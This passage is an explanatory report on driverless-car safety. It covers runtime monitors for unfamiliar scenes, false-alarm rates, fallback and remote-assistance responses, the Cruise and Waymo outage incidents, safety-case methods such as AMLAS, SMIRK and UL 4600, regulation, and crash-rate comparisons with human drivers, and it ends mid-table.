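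No report mentions that Waymo narrowed its ODD for this fault. Doing so would have been difficult, because police often take over a junction without notice after a crash or a power cut. Waymo relied instead on a software update, which it began installing in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it finished on 6 November. The whole fleet drove with the fault for the four months before the first installations. Waymo has identified only the one collision that the fault caused.

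## Recognising an unfamiliar scene on the road and responding to it

Engineers can retrain a model or narrow its operating limits only after somebody has noticed a problem, so a vehicle that meets an unfamiliar scene must rely on the software already on board. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the perception model and estimates when its output is unreliable. The monitor improves safety only if the vehicle then does something less dangerous than carrying on.

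### Why a network can be confident and wrong

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the score for class *k*, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and a horse walks into the road. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the network cannot output "none of these". If the horse's long legs raise the pedestrian score to 6 and the other two scores are 1, the network labels the horse a pedestrian with a probability of 98.7%.

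Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it raises the score of the correct class on the training examples but never corrects a high score for an object missing from those examples. The 98.7% reflects only how far "pedestrian" is ahead of two other wrong answers. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) reports that networks tend to give over-confident answers in unseen situations, when they should abstain.

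An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a dangerous error. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car behaves safely. Detectors also miss familiar objects. A monitor that measures unfamiliarity will therefore raise alarms about some harmless scenes and miss some dangerous ones.

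### Scores, distances and disagreement

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. It would miss the horse. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Energy-based out-of-distribution detection*, one of several general-purpose methods cited in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study applied to vision-based aircraft landing. In its basic form the energy score is

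*E* = −ln Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, whereas energy also depends on how high they are. Training raises the scores for familiar objects, so their energy is usually very negative.

| Scores for pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 10 | 79% | −12.2 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 79% | −2.2 |
| 6, 1, 1 (the horse) | 98.7% | −6.0 |

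With an alarm threshold of −7, the energy score would flag the horse and the second object but not the first. If the horse had scored 12 for pedestrian, neither measure would have flagged it.

Corbière trains a second network to estimate the probability that the first network gave to the correct class. Suppose the first network is shown a pedestrian and gives 60% to vehicle and 30% to pedestrian. The second network should estimate 30%, even though the largest probability is 60%. Developers can calculate the correct class's probability for labelled pictures, and the second network learns from these to predict it for pictures without labels. This method is meant to detect mistakes on familiar kinds of object, and Corbière uses a further measure to detect mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together.

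Other monitors use the network's internal features, the long list of numbers that represents each input just before the final scores. *A simple unified framework for detecting out-of-distribution samples and adversarial attacks*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, calculates the average features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature varies by about 1 unit within a class and another by about 5, a difference of 5 units is extreme in the first and ordinary in the second. A related method measures the distance to the nearest individual training examples, which works better when a class falls into several separate groups.

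Both methods depend on which details the network has kept. A network trained to separate pedestrians from vehicles may discard the details that distinguish a large mirror from the empty road it reflects. If it does, the mirror's features lie close to those of a road, and the monitor does not flag the mirror as unusual.

A developer can also run several models, trained from different starting points or on different data, and treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose five models give an object probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% of being a pedestrian. The average is 50%, the same as if all five had answered 50%, which might simply mean that the picture is ambiguous. But the spread in their answers shows that the models have generalised differently from their training, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Running five models takes about five times as much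 computing, and comparing them gives no warning when all five make the same mistake. The earlier experiments on redundant networks showed that such errors often coincide.

### Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel

An anomaly score for a whole picture can miss a small object, such as a tyre on the road, because the object changes only a few pixels. Segmentation networks assign every pixel a class, such as road, building or vehicle, so a monitor can also calculate an anomaly score for each pixel and look for a patch that fits no known class.

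Two public benchmarks test how well a method detects unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes has one set of photographs with real objects left on the road and another with objects pasted into street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, with varied and conspicuous objects, and an obstacle track, with small hazards on the road. Researchers usually report two pixel-level scores. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is average precision computed over pixels, and higher is better. FPR95 is the percentage of ordinary pixels that the method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones, and lower is better.

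*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AUPR of 92.83 and an FPR95 of 2.89 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, about the same as an earlier method, Maskomaly. It also reports an AUPR 4.68 points higher than Maskomaly's on the obstacle track and substantial gains on Fishyscapes. Another method, RPL+CoroCL, had the best overall results on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. It was trained with examples of unknown objects, which can help a great deal, but a car may still encounter objects unlike those examples.

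An FPR95 of 2.89% means about 58,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a picture of two million. Software can filter them out if they are scattered, but if they form a patch in the car's path, the car may brake unnecessarily.

SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects. One score measures how well a flagged region overlaps the real object, and another combines missed objects with false ones. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) presents VL-Anomaly, which raises AUPR, a pixel score, by 6.4 points over Mask2Anomaly, a method it builds on. VL-Anomaly's overlap score is slightly lower, at 59.6 against 60.4. Its combined score for small obstacles is nearly unchanged, at 70.1 against 69.8, so better pixel scores evidently do not guarantee that a car will find more objects.

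### Why most alarms are false

Benchmark images contain far more unknown objects than ordinary streets do. Suppose a fleet records 1 million scenes, of which 10 are both dangerous and unfamiliar. Suppose also that a monitor catches 95% of these 10 and falsely flags 1% of the rest.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If the monitor checks one scene a second, a car would average one false alarm every 100 seconds and one real alarm about every 29 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could falsely flag only about one ordinary scene in 100,000.

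Averaging the anomaly score over several readings can reduce its random variation. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent between readings, averaging four readings halves the variation, which cuts the false alarms from 10,000 to about 2 while catching practically all the dangerous scenes. But successive readings of one scene, such as camera pictures of the same pedestrian, are rarely independent. If the correlation between readings is 0.9, about 7,800 false alarms remain. Waiting for three more readings at ten a second also takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres.

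A car can reduce false alarms by reacting only when two monitors with separate sensors both raise an alarm. If a camera monitor and a lidar monitor each have the error rates above, this rule cuts false alarms to 100, but the pair catches only 9 of the 10 dangerous scenes. The reduction in false alarms is smaller if a common cause makes both monitors wrong at once, as can happen with missed pedestrians.

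An ODD monitor checks whether conditions such as rain, visibility, light and location are within the system's stated limits. It can use a rain sensor or a map, so it doesn't have to recognise the unfamiliar object. Developers can also use it to decide where anomaly alarms deserve more attention. Suppose 5% of scenes, such as those in heavy rain, contain 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. If the car reacts to anomaly alarms only in those conditions, it responds to 500 false alarms and catches 7.6 dangerous scenes. It ignores any alarms in the other two dangerous scenes, which could include a horse on a clear afternoon.

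| Arrangement | Dangerous scenes caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Average of four independent readings | 10 | 2 | 6 in 7 |
| Average of four readings, correlation 0.9 | 9.6 | 7,800 | 1 in 810 |
| Two independent monitors must agree | 9.0 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Two monitors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 9.0 | 1,080 | 1 in 120 |
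| Alarms used only in the riskiest 5% of scenes | 7.6 | 500 | 1 in 67 |

### Measuring safety as well as detection

Few studies measure how much a monitor improves safety. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, partly address this gap by separating harmless perception errors from hazardous ones. They ran a standard object detector on street photographs from a public dataset and counted an error as hazardous if the detector missed a stopped car ahead, in the region where a collision would follow.

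They also developed a monitor that learns readable rules linking the detector's errors to conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast. It sorted the conditions into ten groups and marked two as unreliable, including some very dark night scenes on city streets. They excluded those two groups from the ODD, which left 87% of the validation photographs, and then compared their monitor with several others on the remaining photographs.

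| Monitor | Images with a hazardous error flagged | Images with a hazardous error not flagged | Images flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Learned rules (their own) | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous errors, but only by raising needless alarms on three-quarters of the images. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor rarely interfered, but it caught no hazardous errors. They nevertheless claim in the abstract that their monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while keeping the system available. They explain the lack of a safety gain by arguing that the restricted ODD left little danger to remove. The neural network's result counts against that explanation, since the network found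 hazardous errors in the same ODD.

All these percentages come from roughly a dozen hazardous images, so the ranking of the monitors could easily change with more data. The test also used stored photographs, so no car reacted to an alarm. A real tracker would compensate for some of the errors. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, the tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive missed detections, and a crash follows after five more. Establishing whether a monitor prevents crashes requires a closed-loop test. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes recent work of this kind, including the Fail2Drive benchmark, on which driving models still perform worse on routes with rare events than on matched ordinary routes.

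### Slowing, stopping and handing over

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down. The car in the earlier example needs 30 metres to stop from 30 mph but only about 13 metres from 20 mph. Slowing also lets the perception system take more readings before the car reaches the object. A false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds, so slowing is suitable for alarms that are usually wrong. However, a car that slows every two minutes for no visible reason will annoy the drivers behind it and may cause rear-end crashes.

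When a driverless vehicle cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. The driving that gets it there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or continue to a car park. The best choice depends on the surroundings, because a stop that may be harmless in a quiet street could kill somebody on a freeway or a level crossing.

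Software can prepare for an unfamiliar scene before an alarm. *AutoAgent0* describes a method called Fallback-Safe MPC, which combines a perception monitor with a planner that always keeps a safe fallback available. In city driving, this principle would stop a car from entering a junction unless it could also get out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes systems that use large language models to choose a fallback when something unfamiliar appears. Such a model may recognise a situation nobody programmed it to handle, but developers have to test it for the same weaknesses as other learned models.

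A Level 3 car can ask its user to take over, but somebody reading a book needs time to look up and understand the road. If that takes ten seconds at 40 mph, the car travels about 180 metres, so a handover cannot help with an unknown object 40 metres ahead, and the car has to respond by itself. Handovers suit problems the car can detect in advance, such as heavy rain or the end of a mapped road. Frequent false alarms would teach users to ignore the requests.

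A driverless taxi can ask remote staff instead. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff answer questions from the driving software rather than continuously watching the cars. The software can accept or reject their advice. The typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A person then needs at least a few seconds to understand the picture, so the help is usually useful only when the car is slow or stationary. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

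*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, found that none would disclose how often their cars need this help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge how many vehicles each member of staff can support. All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that followed incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

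### Cruise's pull-over in October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, owned by General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before hitting her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that, in Exponent's view, the car could not have predicted the accident. The car slowed only slightly before the impact, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

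The car then moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had classified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to respond to one by pulling over to the kerb.

Two more perception errors contributed. The woman was no longer in view of the lidar. A camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her. Fox Business also reports that the car misjudged its position and failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over even under its own rule.

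The rule itself was a fault in the driving decision. Clearing the lane makes sense after a scraped door, but it is dangerous when the software has just lost track of a pedestrian. Staying still would have blocked a lane, but moving risked the outcome that occurred. The designers could have treated a missing pedestrian as a reason to stay put after any type of collision. The operating limits played no part, since the car was on an ordinary city street where it was meant to drive.

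Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall notice, movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. This is an objection to treating a pull-over as the safe choice by default. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included a claim that the company had not disclosed the second movement at their meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the reports Cruise commissioned, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%.

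### The San Francisco power outage

A stationary car can also endanger people far from it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

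Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had few problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

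Suppose ten staff answer cars' requests for help and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in the queue will wait 15 minutes. A company that sets staffing by average demand assumes that its cars will need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars send the same question at once.

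Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that not all of these were at dark signals, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says staff or emergency crews had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long stopped vehicles had blocked traffic, so a stop in this count could be a brief delay or an hour-long blockage of a junction.

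*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that others obstructed firefighters on their way to the substation fire and a second fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its workers were dealing with the emergency.

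Reports of these incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars already on the road still had to finish their trips and return through the same dark junctions, and some blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

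The cars recognised most of the dark signals, so perception was not the main problem. The confirmation rule was a driving decision that Waymo had adopted when its fleet was smaller, and Waymo had no plan for withdrawing the cars before they sent more requests than its staff could handle. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

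Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so its cars ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check at many junctions at once, and a car that mistakes a working signal for a dark one would be more likely to drive on.

Neither change helps a car that cannot reach the staff at all. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do the same across a wider area. Several companies in the Markey report say their cars will typically pull over on their own if they cannot reach remote staff in time. A car can do this only if it finds somewhere to stop, which is harder in gridlocked traffic.

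San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that required new rules.

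## Arguing that the vehicle is safe enough to release

Before releasing a driverless car, its developer has results from supervised driving, labelled encounters, simulations and runtime monitors. None of these is enough on its own to justify release. A conclusive crash record would require so much driving that the car would have to be deployed first, and an encounter test covers only the conditions somebody specified. Developers therefore combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

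### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the detector misses no more than 1 in 100,000 pedestrians". The evidence might be a test of 300,000 encounters without a miss. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The test supports this claim only if the encounters are independent, the labels are correct, and the test conditions resemble the streets where the car will drive. Each condition becomes a further claim that needs its own support. The case keeps branching in this way until every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption.

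Engineers often draw the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions. A reviewer can then quickly spot unsupported claims.

### One branch from crashes down to test data

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer claims its car will have no more than two serious crashes with pedestrians per 100 million miles. The developer allows one for missed pedestrians, as in the earlier error budget, and one for mistakes in planning and control. This claim depends on six other claims.

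| Supporting claim | Evidence | What this evidence cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| The car has one critical encounter per 100 miles, and one miss in ten ends in a serious crash | Driving logs, crash reconstructions | That new streets will be like the old ones |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in the specified conditions | 300,000 independent labelled encounters without a miss | How it performs in conditions nobody specified |
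| The specified conditions cover the operational design domain (ODD) | Data specification, hazard lists, fleet logs | That no rare condition is missing |
| The car recognises unfamiliar scenes and responds safely | Monitor's error rates, closed-loop tests | How it handles scenes unlike those tested |
| After detecting a pedestrian, the car reacts safely often enough to stay within the planning allowance | Simulation, track tests | That simulated people and brakes behave like real ones |
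| The company will notice if any of these claims stops being true | Monitoring in service, with limits that trigger a halt | That the car is safe on its first day |

Mistakes often occur when developers combine two of these claims. For example, a monitor justifies allowing the detector twenty times as many misses only if it catches 95% of those misses and the car then responds safely every time. A monitor that flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes may not meet this condition, because many misses involve ordinary pedestrians, whom it may not flag.

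Doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six claims, their confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%.

### The AMLAS procedure

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage procedure, developed at the University of York, for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component.

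1. Scoping. Developers work out which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet. For example, it might have to identify people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. Safety requirements. They turn these into measurable requirements for the model, covering both its performance and its robustness to changes such as different lighting.
3. Data. They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
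4. Learning. They train several candidate models, choose one using the internal test data, and record the reasons for each decision.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data, with at least one check for every safety requirement.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios, and make sure the system can tolerate the errors they expect.

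Each stage ends with a template argument, which the developers complete with their own evidence. If they fail at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model, and to hide that data from the model's developers. Otherwise the developers may fix the particular examples in the test without fixing the general weakness. The guidance also allows mathematical proofs, but warns about their limits. A proof that a network's output stays the same when pixels change slightly does little to show how the network will perform in rain.

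AMLAS doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or miss rate. It takes the vehicle's risk target as an input, so developers can follow it perfectly and still argue for releasing an unsafe vehicle if that target is wrong. They also have to make their own argument that the test platform adequately represents the real one, which is among the hardest claims to support.

### SMIRK, a published example

Companies rarely publish a full safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes as hard as it can.

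Before braking, SMIRK also runs a "safety cage", which includes a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images like those in the training data. If the reconstruction is poor, the software treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. Borg and colleagues chose this design because a human driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but can do little about sudden braking for no reason.

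The ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright and either stand still or move in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

The developers trained the network on three simulated people. A separate company led the verification, using three figures that were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

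| Result on verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The safety cage brought false detections within the limit, but SMIRK then missed about 18 times as large a share of nearby pedestrians. In the published breakdown, the construction worker accounted for 92% of the extra misses. Missed images of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If each pedestrian appeared in about the same number of nearby images, SMIRK missed the worker in 8 to 9% of those showing him, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole.

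SMIRK was also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the component had met all its requirements. They examined the child separately as the most difficult case because the detector made the most errors on him overall, but most of those errors were at distances outside the ODD.

The limits have a weak basis. The team took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and then checked the figure through feasibility and system tests. They did not derive it from a crash-rate target, which is how the limit in the pedestrian example above was set. The 93% also applies to single images, so it cannot be compared directly with a limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters.

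The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that they covered every pair of values. SMIRK started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car started at 16 metres a second and hit her at 15.99. It had roughly a second to brake, so a reviewer should ask why its speed hardly changed. The team counted both collisions as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

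Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and SMIRK passed again. Even if all 50 tests had been a random sample of encounters, 50 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than 6% of encounters. SMIRK also ignored every cube, cone, sphere and pyramid in the system tests, but these shapes are much easier to tell from people than real roadside objects are. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

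### What UL 4600 adds

AMLAS covers one component, whereas UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle throughout its life. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the standard does not require a particular technology, and the third edition added examples for driverless trucks.

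UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address. In the pedestrian example, AMLAS would help the developer support the claim about the detector's miss rate. UL 4600 would also require the developer to consider topics such as damaged sensors and foreseeable misuse. Its scope clause, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and states that design teams are expected to add their own items to the lists.

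UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide from 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team make the detailed technical assessment. The company does not have to publish the safety case, and the assessment report covers only conformance to the standard. A company could therefore announce that it conforms to UL 4600 without disclosing what miss rate it claims or how it tested that claim.

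### Who decides on release

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not whether software can recognise a pedestrian. NHTSA does not approve a driving system before release, although it can investigate and seek a recall afterwards.

States control access to their roads. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and the state's utilities commission licenses passenger services. The DMV can withdraw permission, as it did for Cruise in 2023 and for Waymo's freeway driving in 2026. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but relies largely on the companies' own statements that their vehicles meet the conditions.

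The European Union requires approval before an automated vehicle can be sold. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a national authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and management system, and a technical service tests the vehicle. When the EU adopted the regulation, it limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year. National and local authorities can still decide where driverless services may operate.

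Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to the transport secretary, who may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A named company must take responsibility for how it drives. In 2025 the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services under separate permits from spring 2026.

The United Nations adopted common rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service. According to a March session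 report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on this management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, which makes the quality of the review very important.

A UN official expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM reported a date about a month after the vote, but January is more plausible because the underlying agreement gives countries six months to object.

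Countries that apply the regulation under this 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. This saves manufacturers repeated reviews, but a lenient authority in one country could let an unsafe vehicle into many others. The United States, Canada and China voted for an identical set of rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The US government must now consider adopting the rules into its own law but does not have to do so. If it adopted them and kept self-certification, American manufacturers would judge their own safety cases, while European ones would submit theirs to an authority.

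### Defects a reviewer should look for

Some of the miles offered as evidence may have been driven with earlier software. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles without a serious crash, but only 2 million of them with the release submitted for approval. If all those miles counted, they would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.06 per million miles, which is better than Waymo's human benchmark of 0.10 for Phoenix. The 2 million miles show only that it is below 1.5. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that even fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) makes earlier validation of a model obsolete. The older miles may still be informative, but the developer has to show why the changes do not matter.

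A team that collects both the training and test data tends to choose the same streets, cameras and labelling rules for both, so the test repeats the omissions in the training data. Trying many models on the same test set also makes it more likely that an inadequate one passes by luck. If 20 inadequate models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A reviewer should therefore ask how many models the team tested, as well as how the chosen one scored.

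Assumptions about exposure to critical encounters often receive less attention than the detector. If a developer measures one critical encounter per 100 miles in the suburbs and then launches in a city centre where there are three, the same miss rate causes three times as many serious crashes per mile. Tests of the detector would not reveal this increase because the detector is the same in both places.

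Finally, the authors may have looked only for evidence in their favour. Signs of this include a safety case that reports no failed tests, pass marks chosen after the results were known, and averages with no breakdown by type of pedestrian. A reviewer can ask what result would have stopped the release, and whether anyone looked for one.

### Whether safety cases find faults

Critics argue that this last defect is built into the method. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to believe it. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

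The best-known example is an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. He still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that focused on risk and that the people operating the aircraft would understand and use.

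Defenders reply that engineers make assumptions whether or not they write them down, and that a reviewer can challenge only the written ones. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance methods, recommend recording and answering each "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false.

SMIRK offers some support to both sides. Its developers discovered during testing that the safety cage was unreliable at close range, so they turned off part of it for objects within 10 metres. But they also declared every requirement met, although their own tables showed a problem with the construction worker. Outsiders can find that problem because the team published the tables. Most companies keep theirs confidential, so only their own staff, a hired assessor or a regulator could find a similar problem. There is little experimental evidence on how well safety cases work in general, because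 companies rarely develop the same system both with and without one.

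## Comparing the fleet's crashes with those of human drivers

A safety case predicts that a vehicle will be safe enough, and the fleet's crashes test that prediction. The test compares the fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A company can count its own crashes and miles fairly easily, but most of the dispute is about which human crashes and miles to compare them with.

### Matching the human benchmark to the fleet

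Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from state police records of crashes and official estimates of how far people drive. Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo researcher, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the company limits these data to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the counties it serves.

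A county average can still mislead, because crash rates differ from one district to the next. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so that their average is 2.8. For a fleet that does half its driving downtown, the benchmark should be 4, the rate human drivers would average if they split their miles the same way. Waymo makes this adjustment for small areas of each city.

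It cannot do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles then than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

The next correction is for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. In Phoenix, this raises the rate from 1.33 to the benchmark of 1.95 per million miles. Waymo does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. Leaving these rates uncorrected probably favours the human drivers a little.

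Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, for the reason given earlier. Both also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so a stationary robotaxi that makes a driver swerve into another car isn't counted. A human-driven car that did the same wouldn't be counted either, but the omission matters more if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Assigning fault would focus the comparison on the software's own mistakes, but the company writes the crash descriptions, and its wording can influence the person or model assigning fault. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code crash descriptions from all US operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model was given only the descriptions, and it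 coded the automated vehicle as the striking one in 7 of those crashes.

Counting crashes regardless of fault also makes a large reduction harder to achieve. If other people cause half of a typical driver's crashes, a fleet that never caused a crash would have only 50% fewer. To do better, it would also have to avoid some of the crashes that other people would otherwise cause.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

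By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas. These were still the latest figures on its safety page in late November. Waymo publishes percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in this table are calculated from those.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
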